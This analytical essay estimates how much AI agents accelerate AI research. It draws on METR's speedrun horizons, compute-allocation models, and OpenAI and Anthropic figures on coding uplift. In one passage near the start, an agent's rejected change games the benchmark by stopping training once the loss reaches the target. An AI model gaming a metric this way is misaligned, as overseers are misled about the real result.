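|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If METR had counted contributors' general thinking, the horizons would probably lie between the last two rows. On the other hand, some of the agents' gains were of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One change he rejected stopped training as soon as the loss touched the target. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by studying how long each training step took. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, largely by varying the same few settings.

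Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, but less than a tenth of the contributors' costs. A full $10,000 run therefore typically included $7,000 to $9,000 of chip time. Opus 4.8 used around $5,000 of chip time for each 1% gain, more than 20 times as much as the contributors. Part of the difference comes from METR's setup, which kept all 32 chips available whether or not the agent had a good use for them. METR expects a leaner setup would cut costs considerably without raising the largest gain much. Still, a lab with a fixed stock of chips cares more about gain per GPU-hour than gain per dollar, and by that measure these agents compare much worse with people than their horizons suggest.

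The parallel runs reduced the time agents spent waiting, compared with earlier trials on a single machine. Agents used up their model budget about twice as fast, but their experiments became only slightly more ambitious.

Newer models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The horizon also covers only agents working alone, but researchers usually work with agents.

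### Seven hundred five-minute runs

Agents can try many more ideas when each test is tiny. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. The agent trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the change if the loss improves, and tries another. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

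About one in 35 attempts succeeded. One GPU could complete at most 288 five-minute runs a day, however fast the agent proposed changes, so 700 full runs would have taken about 58 hours. The agent would have had to choose better changes to learn more from the same GPU.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, measured how much that choice matters. They gave every search method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and didn't count language models' inference time toward the 24 hours. Experimental compute was therefore fixed while the quality of the search varied. All methods started from a loss of about 0.991.

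| How the next trial was chosen | Best loss, average of three searches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.9873 | 0.004 |
| By Opus 4.6, free to edit the code | 0.9770 | 0.014 |
| By TPE, a statistical search program | 0.9768 | 0.014 |
| By a different search program, with Opus 4.6 choosing about 30% of trials | 0.9739 | 0.017 |

Choosing well made the same compute almost four times as productive as choosing at random. But a conventional program with no built-in knowledge of language models did as well as Opus 4.6. The best combination improved on that program by only about a fifth, and this is uncertain because each method had three searches. People had also helped the conventional program by setting the ranges of the 14 settings it could change.

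More time would have added little, since Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials, or roughly one day on one GPU. Neither method was likely to find something like Muon by adjusting settings for a second day.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for these quick gains and early plateaus. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but agents can reach only the low ones. With their symbols changed to avoid a clash with those above, the equation is

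apples left = h × e^(−uP − vM) + (1 − h) × e^(−uP)

P is the amount spent on people and M the amount spent on agents. People and agents find apples at rates u and v, and h is the share of apples that agents can reach. The first term counts the remaining low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples, the low ones. For each $1,000 spent, people find low apples at a rate of u = 0.05 and agents find them at a rate of v = 0.5, which is ten times as fast.

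| Budget | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12% | 5% |
| $2,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 28% | 22% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $20,000 | 30% | 63% |

Agents gain quickly because they are cheap and many low apples remain. They level off because spending on agents appears only in the first term, so they cannot pick the other 70% at any budget. People overtake them at a budget of just under $7,000, which is the agents' expenditure horizon in this example.

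At that budget, one agent and one person each pick about 29% of the apples. A second agent with the same budget raises the agents' total to only 30%, while a second person raises the people's total to 50%. The second agent adds little because the agents run out of improvements they can find. The parallelisation penalty plays no part, since the agents don't get in each other's way.

The best plan is to spend on agents until another dollar spent on them would add no more than a dollar spent on people, and then to switch to people. In the example, the switch comes at $2,700. A lab with $10,000 that follows this plan picks 46% of the apples, more than agents or people could pick alone. The $2,700 spent on agents replaces about $5,000 of human work.

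After the switch, people pick the remaining apples at the same proportional rate as before. Agents have moved the lab ahead once but haven't made later human research faster. A new AI model with a longer reach produces another jump. In the standard models, by contrast, better AI raises the pace of research for as long as the lab uses it. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

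They also consider what happens if the improvements agents find make the next generation of agents more capable. Progress then continues without people if a small gain in capability lets agents find enough new improvements to give the following generation a larger gain. This depends on how many improvements lie just beyond what agents can do today, which is hard to know before anyone has found them.

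People's constant proportional return in the model matches the steady 16 hours per 1% in the speedrun, though that estimate may not be reliable. The model fits agents less closely. METR found that newer models' gains kept growing as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, by a similar amount each time spending doubled. Gains that grow this way have no ceiling, although agents would still fall behind people whose gains grow in proportion to spending. A sharp limit on which apples agents can reach is probably too simple, and some apples may just take them far longer to find.

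The model also implies that an agent's horizon depends on the code it is given. If other agents have already worked on the code, few low apples remain and the horizon is shorter. Record 78 already included some improvements by agents, which may have reduced METR's figures. This limits the use of horizons for prediction, since METR (2026) points out that a horizon would need to be stable across tasks to predict an agent's performance on an untested one. Cunningham and Shetty's own estimates are loose, valuing the agents of March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another. Opus 4.8's $3,300 corresponds to 22 hours at METR's wage.

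Their model assumes that progress comes only from thinking, and they acknowledge that it leaves out scarce compute for experiments. Adding this limit could change which researcher a lab should use. If the chips are already fully used, every test by an agent displaces a test by a person, so the relevant measure is apples found per GPU-hour. Suppose the agents in the example find low apples ten times as fast per dollar as people do, but need ten times as much chip time for each apple. Using them would still save the lab money, but it would slow progress. An agent that succeeds once in 35 attempts is useful when each attempt takes five minutes on one GPU, but impractical when each takes a week on thousands of GPUs.

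Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find fewer improvements in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They expect more improvements in areas where tests are quick and cheap, such as the prompts and software around a finished model.

### Trading time against compute

In nearly all these cases, a longer project also used more GPU-hours. A thought experiment can vary research time while holding compute fixed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) describes three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of research time. This is a more detailed version of Greenblatt's argument about a company with slow staff.

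| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's mix | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

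NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it replaces its staff with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast. AutomatedCorp gets 50 years because that is how long one calendar year would feel to its researchers.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times as fast. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the two steps differ.

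As with the simpler version of the argument, the explanation could be that labour and compute are complements. Greenblatt and Lifland discount large workforces heavily, so they count a fivefold cut in staff as a cut of about threefold, and a 50-fold increase as an increase of about threefold. With the 50-fold differences in time included, SlowCorp has roughly 1/160 of NormalCorp's labour and AutomatedCorp has roughly 160 times as much as NormalCorp. The table shows the resulting total research effort, ignoring differences in ability.

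| Formula | Labour's weight | SlowCorp achieves less by a factor of | AutomatedCorp achieves more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 1/2 | 13 | 13 |
| CES, rho = −0.2 | 1/2 | 23 | 6.8 |
| CES, rho = −0.4 | 1/2 | 38 | 4.2 |
| CES, rho = −0.2 | 1/3 | 10 | 3.3 |

The last row reproduces Greenblatt's tenfold handicap for SlowCorp but gives AutomatedCorp only a 3.3-fold advantage. The handicap and the advantage are equal only if the elasticity of substitution (sigma) is 1.

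Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection with the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is like this, again because its compute has grown so much since 2012. The reply is again that the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown.

In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt replies that if large experiments were the bottleneck, AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to its size. A training run of about 10^25 calculations, for example, might use 1,000 times less compute. He estimates that this loss equals a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast research could make up. A commenter asks whether researchers could have developed tool use or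 reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2. If models that small can't learn a skill at all, researchers can't find out how to teach it by experimenting on them.

Another commenter thinks SlowCorp is the wrong comparison. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, while NormalCorp has 2,500, and today's methods give researchers no sensible way to use that many. A company that had always had so much compute and so little labour would have automated its searches for good settings and learned to finish large training runs in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a company that had no time to adapt. The commenter can't picture the adapted company well enough to guess how much slower it would be. This objection weakens the original guess of a tenfold slowdown, and so also the case for an equally large gain.

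The two steps also change researchers' ability in different ways. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to the level of its best. If a few people make most of the important decisions, losing the best researchers matters more than improving the rest. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this could make the two steps unequal.

A commenter also objects that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that someone would still have to combine their work and divide the compute among them. The commenter expects a speed-up closer to 10 times than 20. Greenblatt replies that even under a harsh parallelisation penalty, 50 times as many researchers would provide the equivalent of about five times as much labour, and that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable.

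Delay becomes a problem again for researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, because a two-day run is like a 100-day wait to them. They could spend that time studying old results, writing code and planning the next test, but they would still have to wait for the answer. One commenter suggests that the argument depends on how much an experiment improves when its designers have longer to think about it, and tentatively expects those returns to diminish quickly. RE-Bench and the speedrun can't show whether they do, because people in both could keep running tests while they thought. A direct test would give researchers the same number of runs but different amounts of time between them.

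## What changes when the added researchers are AI systems?

AI systems that do research run on chips, so a lab with a fixed amount of research compute has to divide it between running those systems and running their experiments.

### Dividing the chips

Let R be the lab's total research compute, s the share that runs AI researchers, and p the labour that each unit of that compute produces. The value of p rises when models become cheaper to run or better at research. If AI systems do all the research, then

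L = p × s × R

E = (1 − s) × R

In a Cobb-Douglas function, where compute has an exponent of a and labour has an exponent of 1 − a, research effort is

F = R × p^(1 − a) × s^(1 − a) × (1 − s)^a

Effort is highest when (1 − a)/s = a/(1 − s), which gives s = 1 − a. The best share of compute for running researchers therefore equals labour's exponent.

With an exponent of 1/3 on labour, the lab should use a third of its compute to run researchers and the rest for experiments. If it then moved 1% of its experimental compute to researchers, labour would rise by 2%, because researchers had half as much compute as experiments did. That would add two thirds of a per cent to effort, but the 1% cut in experimental compute would subtract the same amount, so the lab would gain nothing.

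Since p appears only as a separate factor, it doesn't affect the best split of compute. If running each researcher takes a tenth as much compute, the lab still uses a third of its compute to run them. It gets ten times the labour, and effort rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15.

Small mistakes in the split reduce research effort only slightly. A lab that should spend a third of its budget on researchers but spends half gets 94% of the maximum effort. If it spends a tenth, it gets 82%, and if it spends 1%, it gets 40%.

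Under the CES formula, the best split does depend on p:

s/(1 − s) = [(1 − a)/a]^sigma × p^(sigma − 1)

If labour and compute are complements, sigma is below 1 and the exponent on p is negative, so the lab should give researchers a smaller share of its compute when they need less of it to run. It still ends up with more labour, but uses part of the saved compute to run more experiments. If labour and compute are substitutes, researchers should get a larger share. The table starts from a lab whose best split gives a third of its compute to researchers, and shows the new best split and the gain in effort as researchers need less compute.

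| Formula | Sigma | Researchers' share, 10 times cheaper | Share, 100 times cheaper | Effort, 10 times cheaper | Effort, 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, rho = −0.5 | 0.67 | 19% | 10% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| CES, rho = −0.2 | 0.83 | 25% | 19% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 33% | 33% | 2.15 | 4.6 |
| CES, rho = 0.33 | 1.5 | 61% | 83% | 3.0 | 16 |

With rho at −0.2, even free researchers would raise effort only about 11-fold, and by then the lab would be using all its chips for experiments.

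Today's labs also employ people, who supply labour without using chips. If people and AI systems were interchangeable and people supplied H units of labour, the best share in the Cobb-Douglas case would be

s = (1 − a) − a × H/(p × R)

or zero if this is negative. Here p × R is the labour the lab would get by using all its chips to run researchers. With a labour exponent of 1/3, the lab should run no AI researchers until p × R exceeds twice its human labour. When p × R is 2.02 times human labour, the best share is 0.3%, and when it is 20 times, the best share is 30%. A tenfold improvement in AI researchers can thus justify a roughly 90-fold increase in their share of compute, after which the share barely moves.

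In practice, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, extra inference compute is less valuable because some tasks still need people, so the best share of compute to spend on inference would be below a third.

### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

In July 2026, OpenAI's announcement of a new model family, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't disclose the starting share, but it must have been 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. If it reached a third, it started at about 0.3%, and if it reached 2%, it started at 0.02%. The lab could therefore be close to the best split in the Cobb-Douglas example or far from it.

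The increase isn't good evidence that labour and compute are substitutes. In the formula without people, for a tiny share to rise 100-fold, researchers would have to become 10,000 times cheaper if sigma is 1.5, or 18 times cheaper if sigma is 2.58, which is Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute. A simpler explanation is that coding agents became good enough to take over work from people, as in the example with human staff. OpenAI may also have been using too few agents before.

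Over the same six months, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) used by agents inside the company grew only about 22-fold. If both figures cover the same work, each token now takes at least four to five times as much compute, perhaps because staff switched to larger models. But the token count may include sales, finance and other teams, whose use could have grown more slowly. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

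Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison (2026) estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median was near zero in February and about $150 in June and early July.

These numbers allow a rough guess at the share. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940. Over 250 working days, that is at least $235 million per 1,000 researchers, or 2.6% of the $9 billion that Epoch AI projected for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. A few very heavy users could make the true average much higher. But OpenAI's customer prices presumably exceed its costs, and its R&D compute budget has probably grown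 since 2025, both of which would lower the share. For a research staff of one or two thousand, a share of a few per cent in August seems more likely than a third.

OpenAI also reports that agents in its research organisation do 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. Before June, they did less work in total than the people did. At $940 per researcher, a day of agent work costs at least $300. The same money would rent 100 to 200 H100-hours at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. Whether the agent's work is worth more than the experiment it displaces depends on what the agent does and how many experiments are already running.

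### From eight times the code to three times the output

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per person as they had before 2025. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much this had raised researchers' total output. He calls this measure researcher uplift, U. An uplift of 3 means AI helps as much as making every researcher three times as fast at everything.

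Let c be the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, and M the increase in code output. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and AI doesn't speed up the other work, then

U = M^c

Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, so eightfold code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

For other degrees of substitution, he uses a CES function:

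U = [c × g^(sigma − 1) + (1 − c)]^(1/(sigma − 1))

M = g^sigma / U^(sigma − 1)

Here g is how much faster researchers write code, and sigma is the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work, not between research labour (L) and experimental compute (E). M and g can differ because researchers may change how much time they spend on coding. Setting M to 8 gives these results.

| Sigma, coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
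|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If the two are strong complements, researchers who code faster move most of their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they need a far larger speed-up per hour of coding, and the hours they save raise the rest of their output. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code.

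This stability is partly a coincidence. When sigma is around 1, changing it has almost no effect on U if M is close to e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8. The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding, which Kwa based on what people he asked found reasonable. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

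Observing M also gives some information about sigma. If coding and other work were perfect complements and each took half the time, even infinitely fast coding could only double code output, because the other work would then take up all of people's time. Kwa thinks the true speed-up per hour is below 23 and that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies a sigma of at least 0.5. This rules out a very tight limit from researchers' other tasks, but gives no evidence about whether experimental compute is a tight limit.

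### When extra code is worth less

All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In another version, Kwa divides coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes work much less. If each took half of coding time, for example, eightfold output implies that low-stakes coding became 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Researcher uplift is then 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 over the mixes he considers plausible.

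AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that AI-written code has become much wordier recently. In late 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, code per person was 2.5 times the earlier level. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the earlier level.

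Some of the new code may be barely worth writing. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. Anthropic says Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one kind of software error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting them as four years of research labour would exaggerate the gain. People may also use AI for work they find fun, or misjudge how much time it saves. In the METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

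Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he relies too heavily on one number. Rush suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half the code might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. AI could also be helping with other work. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift estimate of 2.83 rises to 3.22.

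### From output to progress

Raising output per researcher increases L, which speeds up progress in the formulas for research effort. Kwa uses the exponents Greenblatt proposed, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these exponents, multiplying output per researcher by 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a multiplier of 3.52, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of coding.

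The table applies three formulas with experimental compute fixed. Its last row uses the median answer from a poll that Anthropic took in March 2026. The company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than they would have without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median was about four times as much.

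| Estimate of researcher uplift | Labour exponent 1/3 | CES, rho = −0.5, equal weights | Labour exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, from Rush's adjustments | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 2.5, Kwa's central estimate | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4, staff poll | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Progress doubles in only one cell. The speed-up can be modest even without an unusually tight compute limit, because even with a fairly high labour exponent, a 2.5-fold uplift makes progress only 1.7 times as fast.

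These figures ignore the compute that agents use. Under Greenblatt's exponents, if coding inference takes 5% of research compute, experiments have 5% less compute and progress is about 2% slower. If coding inference takes a third, progress is 17% slower, and the speed-up falls from 1.77-fold to 1.47-fold. OpenAI's share seems likely to be a few per cent, so the loss is small compared with the gain from the extra labour.

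### Anthropic's figures on automation

Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat below four, since many people may not have considered possible biases in their answers. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, which relied on an earlier staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

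In September Anthropic published a different measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it searched internal records such as Slack messages and rated its AI R&D work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

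Claude leads 26% of the work. If those tasks used to take 26% of people's time and now took none, people could finish everything in 74% of the time, which makes them 1.35 times as fast. With a labour exponent of 0.55, research would progress only 1.18 times as fast. Supervising Claude reduces this gain, while Claude's help with the rest of the work increases it, probably by more.

Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Running around the clock, they would work 90,000 eight-hour days every day. If they were helping 3,000 people, each of whom produced four times as much as they would alone, the agents would add 9,000 days of human work a day, or a tenth of a human workday for each agent workday. Some agents may only be waiting for a run to finish or checking another agent's work, so forecasters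 can't just add 30,000 to L.

### Has progress doubled?

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its report on the capabilities and risks of Mythos Preview (the model's "system card") that the speed-up was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress. Kwa quotes this statement but can't assess it because Anthropic hasn't published its method. He thinks it probably doesn't conflict with his own estimate, since he measures researchers' output and Anthropic measures overall progress.

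Estimates of the speed-up have since risen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5-fold or more. In November METR published an outside review based on internal data and staff interviews. Its main result, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Thezvi writes that METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, gave an interval of about 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

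The overall pace of progress can double without AI causing all of the increase. If AI accounts for just over half of the acceleration, it has made progress about 1.4 times as fast when the doubling is divided by ratios, or 1.5 times when it is divided by subtraction. If AI accounts for nearly all of the acceleration, the figure is close to 2. Staff at METR have drawn stronger conclusions than the central estimate requires. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

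METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The estimate concerns model capabilities, not algorithmic efficiency (A) alone, so larger training runs could account for part of it. But compute was already growing quickly in the earlier period, so it would explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up or each increase had become more valuable.

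Even a doubling caused entirely by AI would not measure the return to labour at fixed experimental compute, because Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time.

### Compute, selection, review, delay or measurement?

Nearly every figure for labour is still larger than the gain in progress. At least five explanations are possible, and several may be true at once.

Poor measurement explains much of the gap between the labour and progress figures. Kwa's formula alone reduces an eightfold increase in code to an uplift below three, and allowing for longer code can reduce that to two. The estimates of progress are also imprecise. Every speed-up of 1.3 or more in the last table falls within METR's interval, so the two sets of figures may not conflict. Greenblatt, whose exponents Kwa used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

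Data from OpenAI give some direct support to the idea that compute limits research. On 7 August, the company restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure computers. In the following week, it used 59% fewer chips for reinforcement learning on models of that class, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. So researchers had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect in a lab short of chips. Active experimenters also each ran more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI links this to its coding agents but notes that its compute also grew a lot. It doesn't say how much compute an average experiment used, so the increase could come from better use of chips, smaller experiments or more chips.

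The same evidence could also mean that labs choose ideas poorly. A lab that chooses badly also has a long queue, and the experiments that replaced the Astra runs may have been less valuable. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. In its April statement, it said the acceleration was in engineering, not research judgement. Up to August, high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what agents at OpenAI wrote. These observations show that AI has added more to coding than to choosing what to do, but not how much faster progress would be with better choices.

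Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and a score to improve. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But their method didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Better judgement might have led the agents to a method that did, and more compute would have let them test at larger scale from the start.

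Human review is a bottleneck at Anthropic, which says that people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. However, the eightfold increase counts code that the company has already merged, so review can't have blocked that code. Review could still slow research by taking up time that people would otherwise spend thinking. OpenAI found that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Neither company has released records of how its researchers divide their time, which would show how much of it goes to review and intervention.

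Delay could explain why the estimates of progress rose later than the labour figures. Code per person at Anthropic was already 5.8 times its old level in the first quarter of 2026, but an improvement affects a released model only after the lab has tested it and finished a training run. If so, progress would keep speeding up for some months even if labour stopped growing. But labour kept growing, so newer and better agents could equally explain the later increase. Waiting for individual experiments to run may matter less, at least when they are small. An Anthropic employee says that models now implement, test and evaluate ideas about ten times faster than before, which would be impossible if the runs had taken up half of the old cycle.

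The published data show that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, and that review hasn't capped code output. They can't separate a shortage of compute from poor selection, or the delayed effect of earlier labour from the immediate effect of more labour. METR saw evidence that might help separate them. By thezvi's account, it found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

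## Can better algorithms loosen the compute limit over time?

The speed-ups discussed so far compare labs at a single moment, with the same algorithms but different amounts of labour. Over a year or two, research also improves the algorithms, so AI researchers take less compute to run and experiments may too. But labs tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

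### Jones's equation over many periods

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−beta) × F^lambda, where F is research effort. A positive beta means that ideas get harder to find as A grows. If lambda is 0.6, beta is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A takes 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as long as the one before. Steady growth in A requires growing effort, and each doubling of effort then produces lambda/beta doublings of A, or 1.2 in this example. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. They note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

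A better seed doesn't help to breed the next one, but a better AI model can help with AI research. Whitfill and Wu therefore write a lab's labour as

L = H + A × K/c

H is human labour, K is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A is 1. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Once people make up a small part of the total, L grows in proportion to A.

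This assumes that an algorithm that halves the compute for training a model also halves the compute for running it, and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates the two kinds of efficiency. They think that reducing the compute for running models currently adds little to progress, because agents in the NanoGPT speedrun found few further improvements after the first few thousand dollars. But counting only the number of AI researchers leaves out the possibility that better algorithms make each one more capable.

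### Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth

Growth is explosive if successive doublings of A get shorter fast enough that the total time for any number of them stays below a fixed limit. For example, if each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, an unlimited number would take only about 15 times as long as the first. Progress would run into physical limits long before that. Whitfill and Wu hold all compute fixed and find a different condition for each range of sigma.

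| Sigma | Condition for explosive growth | Time for each doubling if lambda is 0.6 and beta is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | lambda > beta | Eventually 7% shorter than the last |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − a) × lambda > beta | 15% longer, if labour's weight is 1/2 |
| Below 1 | beta < 0 | Eventually 41% longer |

When sigma is above 1, labour can replace experimental compute almost entirely. As the number of AI researchers grows, the compute term becomes a negligible part of research effort, so a 1% increase in A raises effort by about 1%. Progress accelerates if that gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

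When sigma is exactly 1, effort has no ceiling, but 1% more labour raises it by only (1 − a)%, where 1 − a is labour's weight. The return to research must therefore exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 2 if labour's weight is 1/2 and 3 if it is 1/3.

When sigma is below 1, fixed experimental compute caps effort. Near that cap, more AI researchers add almost nothing, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as A rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because progress would then have exploded even with a fixed number of human researchers.

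Progress can still accelerate for a while when sigma is below 1. Suppose lambda is 0.6, beta is 0.2, rho is −0.2, the weights are equal, and all labour comes from AI systems. Growth in A speeds up until A has risen 32-fold, when growth is 18% faster than at the start. It then slows, returning to about its starting rate once A has risen a thousandfold. A lab in this position would never see explosive growth, but its algorithms would improve a great deal before fixed compute slowed progress much.

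### When experiments get cheaper too

Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms increase the supply of AI researchers but not the supply of experiments. Davidson argued that the number of useful experiments also doubles when A doubles. If so, doubling A doubles both inputs to research effort. Effort then doubles at any value of sigma, so the condition is always lambda > beta.

Suppose better algorithms multiply the useful amount of experimental compute by A^d. If d is 0, experiments need as much compute as before. If d is 1, the compute needed for an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Values between 0 and 1 cover the intermediate cases. The table shows how high the return to research, lambda/beta, must be for explosive growth, assuming ideas get harder to find.

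| Value of d | Sigma below 1 | Sigma 1, labour's weight 1/3 | Sigma 1, labour's weight 1/2 | Sigma above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sigma matters a great deal in the top row but not in the bottom one. Forethought calculated a ceiling of about 30 times today's pace for a rho of −0.2, but that ceiling applies to a fixed supply of experiments. If better algorithms double the useful supply, the ceiling on research effort doubles too.

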